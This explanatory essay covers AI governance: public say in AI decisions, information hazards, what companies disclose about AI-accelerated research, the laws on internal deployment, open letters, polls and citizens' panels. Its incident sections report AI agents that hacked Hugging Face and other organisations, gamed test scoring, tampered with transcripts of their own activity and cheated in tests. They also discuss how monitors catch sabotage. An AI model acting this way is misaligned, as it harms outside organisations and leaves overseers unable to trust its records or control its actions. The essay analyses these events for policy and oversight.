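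The usual objection is that most people don't understand AI well enough to decide anything about it. This is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a training method works, but much weaker for questions about which risks are worth taking. In Bostrom's calculation, for example, the highest acceptable risk depended heavily on how much people valued distant years. Knowing how to train a neural network does not qualify anyone to make that judgement for everyone else.

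Eden describes another way of excluding people, which is to declare the subject illegitimate. Critics had called worries about AI cultish, and an American think tank had called Hawking and Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". Eden thinks such attacks gave the largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. Many critics were also attacking the plots of films like *The Terminator*, in which AI hates people, while most serious writers feared an AI that was indifferent to them.

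He concludes that the issues are too important to "be left to academics & experts". In the same list he objects to leaving them to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines", and the two groups together include most people. Read charitably, he means that anyone may join the discussion but should first find out what the other side believes.

Discussion alone doesn't give anyone a say, however. In 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy proposals, *Industrial policy for the intelligence age*, and invited people to refine or challenge them, or choose among them "through the democratic process". It also offered to collect and organise the feedback. This is better than publishing nothing, but the company wrote the first draft and does not have to act on the replies. People with a right to a say need some way to affect the decision, so the moral premise supports more than discussion.

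### Information hazards and racing

Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards describes risks that arise from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus. Open discussion can mostly avoid this risk by leaving out the recipe. People can debate whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and what to do about it, without knowing how to make one.

It can't avoid the problem completely, because knowing that something is possible can itself be useful. When OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium problem, competitors learned that such a model could exist, even though OpenAI had not explained how to build it.

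In his 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom concluded that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make competition closer. For example, a company that believes it is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still expect to be first. If a rival then reveals that it is only one month behind, the company would lose its lead by running the same tests.

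This is a good reason to be cautious about announcing unreleased capabilities. But secrecy can also cause races. In the late 1950s, many American politicians wanted more missiles because they believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. An agreement to slow down needs openness too, since each company has to know roughly what the others are doing before it can trust them to keep their word.

MIRI has tried both privacy and publicity. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, because it could not tell in advance whether an insight into making AI safe would also help people make AI more powerful. It said that publishing something like interval arithmetic would be harmless, because interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number, limits errors but doesn't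 speed up a computer. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can, so publishing a similar insight could help people make AI more powerful.

MIRI also reported that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings. In public work, they had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and perhaps this made them miss many of the ideas they needed. MIRI expected working privately to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders, more trouble attracting funding and new researchers, and less help for others working on the same problems.

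In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would try to explain the danger to policymakers and the public. According to the MIRI communications strategy, its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its strategy update, MIRI also described candid communication as a good default and a way to bring its ideas into mainstream debate.

The 2024 strategy does not imply that MIRI's earlier secrecy was wrong, because the 2018 policy covered technical results and the 2024 strategy is about warnings. An organisation can keep its results private and still warn everyone. Together the two policies support open discussion but not open research. MIRI's aim had also changed from solving a technical problem, which researchers can do privately, to persuading the world's governments to agree to a ban, which requires telling them why it is needed.

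*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists too much fear of information hazards among the things that could stop people from dealing with existential risk together. If researchers come to see any exchange about the danger as a possible leak, they may not cooperate on preventing it. The paper recommends checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they honestly expect.

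### What openness cannot reveal

The AAAI panel was wrong about how alarmed to be even though, as far as anyone knows, it hid nothing. In 2009 nobody had the evidence that would change researchers' minds a few years later. Open discussion can help people pool their knowledge, but it can't tell them whether returns to AI research will diminish, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it is far more capable, because nobody knows.

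Public discussion also leaves out whatever speakers choose not to mention. MIRI notes that some of its communications work requires discretion. Companies have stronger reasons to be selective, and an outsider reading a frank account of one incident can't tell how many others there were. Finding out requires access to records, which depends on what companies disclose and who may check it.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the evidence. Two people could agree on the chance that AI causes a disaster, say 20 per cent, and on the chance that it helps cure most diseases, yet one would continue developing it and the other would stop. Public discussion might help them see that they differ about values rather than facts, but they would still need a way to decide.

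## What AI companies disclose and what outsiders can learn from it

Most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is in the private records of a few companies. Public tests can't replace it because, as Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself*, they show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up building the next one. Outsiders therefore depend on what a company decides to measure and publish. They can rarely check the result, and even a reliable figure makes no difference unless someone has to act on it.

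### The data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues name three large unknowns in the data their growth model needs: how fast software efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how the companies divide research spending between people and different uses of computing, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report much the same information, along with how people oversee the AI systems that do the research.

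| What outsiders need | What it would show | What was public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | How much progress comes from better methods rather than bigger computers | Outside estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on method and scale |
| Split of research spending | How much research effort is growing, and which input drives it | Fragments from Anthropic and OpenAI |
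| Share of advances made by AI | How much progress depends on AI | Substitutes, such as the share of work that AI leads |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human effort | Outside estimates of total headcount |
| Results when teams get more people or more computing | Whether computing is a bottleneck | No such experiment |
| Defects and incidents in AI-led research | Whether people still catch the mistakes | Some monitoring figures and accounts of some incidents |

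Estimates of software efficiency disagree partly because data on the computing used to train individual models have been scarce since 2024. When a new model does better, outsiders can't easily tell whether its developer found a better method or paid for a longer training run.

The most useful missing figure is the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it gave no starting level. The share could have risen from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent.

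Knowing that share could come close to answering the main question. In one version of their model, the effect of more capable AI on research equals this share multiplied by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. By their other estimates, self-sustaining acceleration requires an effect above about 0.15. At the higher factor, running AI would need to take up at least half of all research spending, and at the lower factor even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Half is not a firm threshold, because the factor comes from old studies and the method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. But if a company disclosed a share of 5 per cent, the case that its loop already sustains itself would look much weaker.

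OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November values the median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than its customers do to run its own models, though. Outsiders also can't work out AI's share of its research spending unless OpenAI reveals what it spends on salaries and experiments.

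Companies could collect some of the missing data cheaply. The best way to find out whether computing is a bottleneck would be to give teams random amounts of staff and computing, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. OpenAI has asked its researchers a related question, what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing. In a separate question about staff, it was 40 per cent.

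### What the published figures leave out

Both companies published new measurements in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates computing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to grade the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no people involved). It concluded that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

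OpenAI instead reports how often its agents finish a task without help. In October, they did so 46 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because a company could have agents that succeed at most of what they try and still assign them little of its research.

Neither figure measures the share of advances that AI makes. If agents run 90 routine experiments while a researcher has the one idea that doubles efficiency, AI has led most of the work but contributed little to the advance. In practice, AI's share of the work may be much larger than its share of the advances, since OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

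The figures on oversight are also hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents. The rate could be low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that would help distinguish these explanations. Testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's working environment, then count how many attempts the monitor catches. If it catches nearly all of them, a low rate of blocked decisions would suggest that the agents rarely misbehave.

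This test is one of 14 measures they suggest, and they recommend reading several together. For example, a company may have good reason to let AI take part in more of its important decisions, but this is much more worrying if defects in AI's work are rising at the same time. They also warn that companies with strong results will probably volunteer them while others leave weak ones out. A fixed list of measures, published on fixed dates, would make such omissions easier to spot.

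People who accept the same published figure may still disagree about what it implies. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold figure and the estimate. Its author guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double progress. If the fourfold gain were real, progress would therefore be close to doubling on Redwood's view, but far from it on Anthropic's. Repeated measurements of both productivity and progress could show who is right.

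Outside reviewers can also show how much evidence supports a company's conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this judgement was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. The conclusion may still have been right, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own employer's product.

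### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. These systems matter most for acceleration because a company can use a new model for research months before selling it. They may also have fewer safeguards than public versions and more access to the company's code and computers.

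The table gives their reading of the rules as of January 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with a code of practice whose signatories agree to more detailed duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered, but "extensive" use is undefined | Covered, but "extensive" use is undefined | Probably covered in most commercial cases |
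| Regular reports | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A high-level safety framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report at any stage of a model's life |

Not all of these rules apply yet. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (both 2026).

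Both state laws require the largest developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But developers must review these assessments only when they decide to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines "extensively". Companies must publish transparency reports only when they release a model to others.

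Timing is another weakness. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, giving it more training and access to more tools. By March it may be far more capable. If the company considered each change minor, it may not have had to disclose any of them before the next quarterly summary. The EU code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but again the company decides which changes are material.

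Regulators also can't easily check what they receive. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and give regulators no independent way to verify them. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code, training data and models, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York's register helps by identifying the developers, though not the systems they use internally. California relies partly on employees, protecting those who handle serious risks if they report concerns, but New York has no equivalent protection.

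These laws are mainly about danger, so a company could comply with all of them without revealing how fast AI is accelerating its research. Chan and colleagues object that current rules either don't cover internal research well enough or don't specify which indicators to report. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its first report in September, and again in November, OpenAI also argued that companies should be legally required to report such indicators publicly.

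### How two incidents came to light

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published a first account that month. On 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports.

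The victim therefore told the public about the attack before the developer knew it was involved. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim to report the attack, which is the situation that worries Kwon and Casper.

The August reports gave the public many details about the attack. METR found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined in, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Chan and colleagues add that the agents tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity. This matters for every disclosure in this area because companies and outside investigators both rely on such transcripts.

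The incident contributed to Amodei's call for a slowdown and also influenced OpenAI's research. The company says its researchers' shift towards safety work sped up significantly afterwards.

The other incident happened in June and involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report only in September, between two and four months later. Until then, unless officials had noticed the access themselves, they could not investigate it, look for similar activity elsewhere or decide whether to warn anyone. People who debated the July attack over the summer also could not compare it with the June incident.

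| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | June |
| Earliest known disclosure to outsiders | 16 July, by Hugging Face | September, to the Australian government |
| Time between them | 3 days | About two to four months |

How much slow disclosure contributed to the Medicare delay depends on when the developer discovered the access. If it knew in June, it withheld the news for months. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had failed, and a disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped. OpenAI's delay in July also came from late discovery, because the company needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents.

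The Medicare case was not the only one with a long delay. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own records, which would be another reason not to keep an incident quiet.

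The American state laws might not have sped up the report to Australia. Their deadlines apply only to incidents that meet a legal definition of "critical", and the reports go to state officials. California's officials may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government, but Kwon and Casper mention no duty under the law to tell a foreign government whose systems are affected.

### Why companies hold information back

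Companies have legitimate security reasons for secrecy. Describing which attacks get past a monitor would help future attackers, and thieves, including foreign governments, have strong reasons to target an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper add that information can also leak from the regulator, through a security breach or a public-records request. These concerns justify withholding technical details, but they hardly apply to the date of an incident or the number of organisations affected.

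Competition is a better reason to keep the spending figures private. A rival that knew how a company divided its computing between experiments and training could infer which approach was working. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public. That would protect each company, but a total could hide an acceleration at one of them. Publishing each company's figures a year late would also protect it, but that would be too late to give early warning.

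A company that describes an incident in detail gives regulators and potential plaintiffs evidence to use, so its lawyers have reason to prefer a short statement. But the law can also encourage disclosure. Once Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, keeping quiet about a major risk became legally dangerous too, which may explain the warning about accelerated research in its amended prospectus.

Some reasons for confidentiality are less respectable. High scores on tests of misbehaviour make a product look bad, and a finding that people add a lot to AI's work could undermine the marketing of AI agents. A regulator should not accept embarrassment as a reason for confidentiality, although outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a security concern.

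### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent inspectors could check confidential records without making them public. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing independent staff inside the companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and with the federal agency that supervises national banks.

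Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of research that AI leads. This would address the worst weakness of the current figures, which is that only the company producing them can check them. It might also shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, provided evaluators could alert an affected government without waiting for the company's permission.

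Access does not guarantee publication, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. A legal right of access, with penalties for misleading the evaluator, would reduce both problems. But it would need inspectors who understand AI research, and the companies are trying to hire the same people.

An evaluator also needs to know what should happen when a measurement looks bad. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) criticises companies for reporting measurements of automation and oversight without proposing levels that would trigger limits. For example, nothing in Anthropic's index requires the company to change course if the share of work that Claude leads rises from 26 to 60 per cent. Anthropic does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but its staff decide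 when the company has reached it.

The same paper points out that defect counts are a lagging indicator, because someone has to find the defects first. Testing whether automated monitors catch sabotage also does not show whether the people in charge still understand the research, since a company could pass that test even if its managers no longer knew why its newest model works.

Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger for a law. The law could apply when a system does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This trigger matches the danger well but depends on the company's description of what the system does. Or the law could apply once a company has used a fixed amount of computing to run a model internally. Inspectors could verify that more easily, but the law might then cover a harmless system that runs all day and miss a dangerous one that runs for an hour.

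## What open letters, polls and citizens' panels have shown

AI companies control most of the evidence about their own systems, but anyone can publicly tell them what they should do. Since 2023, people have done this mainly through open letters, opinion polls and citizens' panels. These may help people understand AI, change what a company or government decides, or only record opinions. Effects on understanding or decisions are hard to demonstrate, because people tend to write letters and commission polls about AI just after some other event has alarmed the public, and that event could also explain the change.

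### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (text reproduced in Stein-Perlman, *FLI open letter*, 2023). In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The famous signatories listed in MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) include Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

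No leading company paused. Six months later, Musk had founded an AI company of his own, and Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop.

The institute still claimed a wider success. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and notes that the EU toughened its AI rules afterwards. But the European Commission had proposed those rules in 2021, and ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention to AI months before the letter. The letter probably made it easier for scientists to voice their worries, but nobody can say how much of the later regulation it caused.

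### A ban with two conditions

The institute's next big letter, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total soon passed 50,000. The signatories named in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

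The range of signatories shows that worry about superintelligence is not confined to one political camp, which a letter from AI researchers alone could not have shown. The Statement sets two conditions for ending the ban, but it does not define a consensus or give a way to measure public support, so signatories could later disagree about whether the ban should end.

Developers carried on, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The Statement may have influenced the bill, since the main demand is the same, but incidents involving AI agents probably influenced legislators more than signatures did. The bill came eleven months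 after the Statement and only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Also in September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called for urgent action in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), citing agents that had cheated in tests and hacked companies.

### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the means to slow development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise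 describes tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of the launch, which compares the number of signatories with each company's staff on LinkedIn. By that count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 people), compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI (350) and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind (199).

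These shares don't measure how many researchers agree with the letter, because LinkedIn's totals include people who sell software or run offices, and because someone may agree and still not sign. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some people thought signing could harm them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it had not changed their minds. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had called in June for an international body able to slow frontier development, a week after Anthropic took up the idea of a slowdown. The week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had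 felt "viscerally", and later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. The attack explains his change of tone at least as well as the letter does.

The letter did help people learn each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who privately wanted the option of slowing down might have assumed that her counterparts at rival companies did not. After 28 July she could check whether they had signed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that people would handle AI wisely, largely because of the letter.

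The letter was less clear about what its signatories fear. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or machines that replace humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and defends it because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right, but the ambiguity also makes each signature less informative. The comments on the letter's website are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball wrote elsewhere that he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

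The letter also seems to have introduced the term "pacing" to the debate. Six weeks after signing it, Amodei titled an essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and politicians and lawyers have argued about pacing since. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American competition law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination.

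Members of both parties in Congress resisted the request. On 8 October the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu both said that slowing AI down was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. Both still want developers to keep a "kill switch", and Lieu's bill would require the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems. That ability is one of the tools a slowdown would need, but Lieu intends it for systems that go wrong, not for controlling the industry's overall pace.

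### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

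- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. The auditors report to the company's board, not to a regulator or the public.

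The AI Responsibility Accord came two months after *Pacing the Frontier* and 17 days after Amodei's essay, but it does not grant what either asked for. The promises cover how each company controls its own models, not how fast the industry as a whole should go, which Trump does not want to limit. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recalls the similar voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. Those came a few months after the pause letter. Both times, campaigners asked for a way to slow development, and companies promised to continue more carefully.

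Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the resulting deadlines for the companies' promises. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be much harder to see whether those auditors find anything and whether the boards act on it.

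### What the polls measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, according to the newest polls. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran one in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the detailed figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Both polls draw on standing panels that the pollsters recruit at random, so people with strong feelings about AI can't sign themselves up.

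| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC | Promoting technological innovation | About 50% extremely or very important |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Effect on you personally | 49% bad, 50% good |
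| ABC/Post/Ipsos | AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | AI eliminating many jobs | 65% high risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Human extinction | 33% high risk |

A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI, but twice as many see a high risk to jobs. This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments on distraction. Hacking ranks first among the risks, probably partly because the poll came three months after the Hugging Face attack.

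*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise both human control and the protection of workers. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important, while a government has to choose between them. Questions that state a trade-off are more useful. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cites a poll in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

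Poll results on superintelligence depend on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute's poll, published with the 2025 Statement, found that 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development and 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait, according to figures quoted under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and a supporter of present policy would not describe it as "fast, unregulated". A year later, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings are compatible, because people can oppose building superintelligent AI without wanting to stop all AI development.

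The word "superintelligence" may become harder to use in polls. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the new name catches on, someone who says they oppose superintelligence may be thinking of a chatbot. It hasn't caught on so far, and Crowell & Moring mention a poll in which 53 per cent preferred the old term and 9 per cent the new one.

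### The public and the experts

The best comparison of public and expert opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which published its results in April 2025. In 2024 it asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States many of the same questions. It recruited the experts from people who had recently presented work at AI conferences.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
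| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Worried that government regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The two groups disagree sharply about whether AI will be good for the country, but largely agree about whether the government will regulate it enough. The first disagreement probably reflects more than a difference in knowledge. The experts know more about the systems, but AI has also given them interesting and well-paid careers, and speaking at conferences doesn't necessarily make them the best judges of what will happen to call-centre workers. The survey also predates the events of 2026, which may have changed the experts' minds too.

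### Whether opinion changed policy

A poll can change a decision only if someone fears or wants what it shows. The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first real test of this. Wiblin, who favours strong rules on AI, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and voters had many other complaints.

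In polls, more Democrats than Republicans are worried about AI, though he also says that the two groups feel roughly the same about it. About three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and 63 per cent of Democrats told Ipsos that it was bad for society, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. There is still broad support for keeping AI under human control.

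Public opinion on AI is far from becoming law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican members of the House to override a veto. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* predicts that they will struggle to pass legislation, since Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Narrow measures have a better chance, and Wiblin suggests that protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and kill switches might attract enough votes from both parties.

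### Panels that hear evidence first

Polls often record opinions on subjects people have barely considered. Deliberative exercises try to find out what people would think after learning about the subject. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin and now based at Stanford, a sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read briefing material checked by people on different sides, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. If a comparison group that skipped the discussions also answers twice, the organisers can separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of news in the meantime. In deliberative polls on other subjects, participants have usually answered more factual questions correctly afterwards.

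Stanford ran such an exercise on AI chatbots for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants in each country thought that AI had had a positive effect. They were also willing to let chatbots behave like humans if users knew they were talking to a machine. These participants were more relaxed about AI than respondents to the American polls of 2026, but the discussions took place three years earlier, and Meta had chosen a subject that suited its business. The discussions covered how a chatbot should behave and did not address whether anyone should build superintelligence.

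Belgium held a citizens' panel during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024, heard from experts and wrote recommendations on the future of AI in Europe. Such recommendations show politicians what a group could agree on but not how many members changed their minds, which a questionnaire before and after could measure. Sixty people are too few to estimate national opinion. Even in a random sample of that size, a 50 per cent result has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 3 for a sample of 1,000. The members were probably also not typical of the public, because they were willing to spend three weekends discussing AI.

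The panel's timing also limited its influence. EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met, so its members could advise on what Europe should do next but not on the main law.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, runs the Global Dialogues, which regularly ask around a thousand people in dozens of countries about AI and let them vote on each other's answers. These include people from countries that American pollsters ignore. But participants join online and do not spend days hearing evidence, so the dialogues are closer to a good international survey than to a citizens' panel.

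An earlier project by the same organisation had a small but traceable effect on a real product. In 2023, the organisation and Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and this model was about as capable as a comparable one and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic then added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train Claude 3, though it had no obligation to adopt the others.

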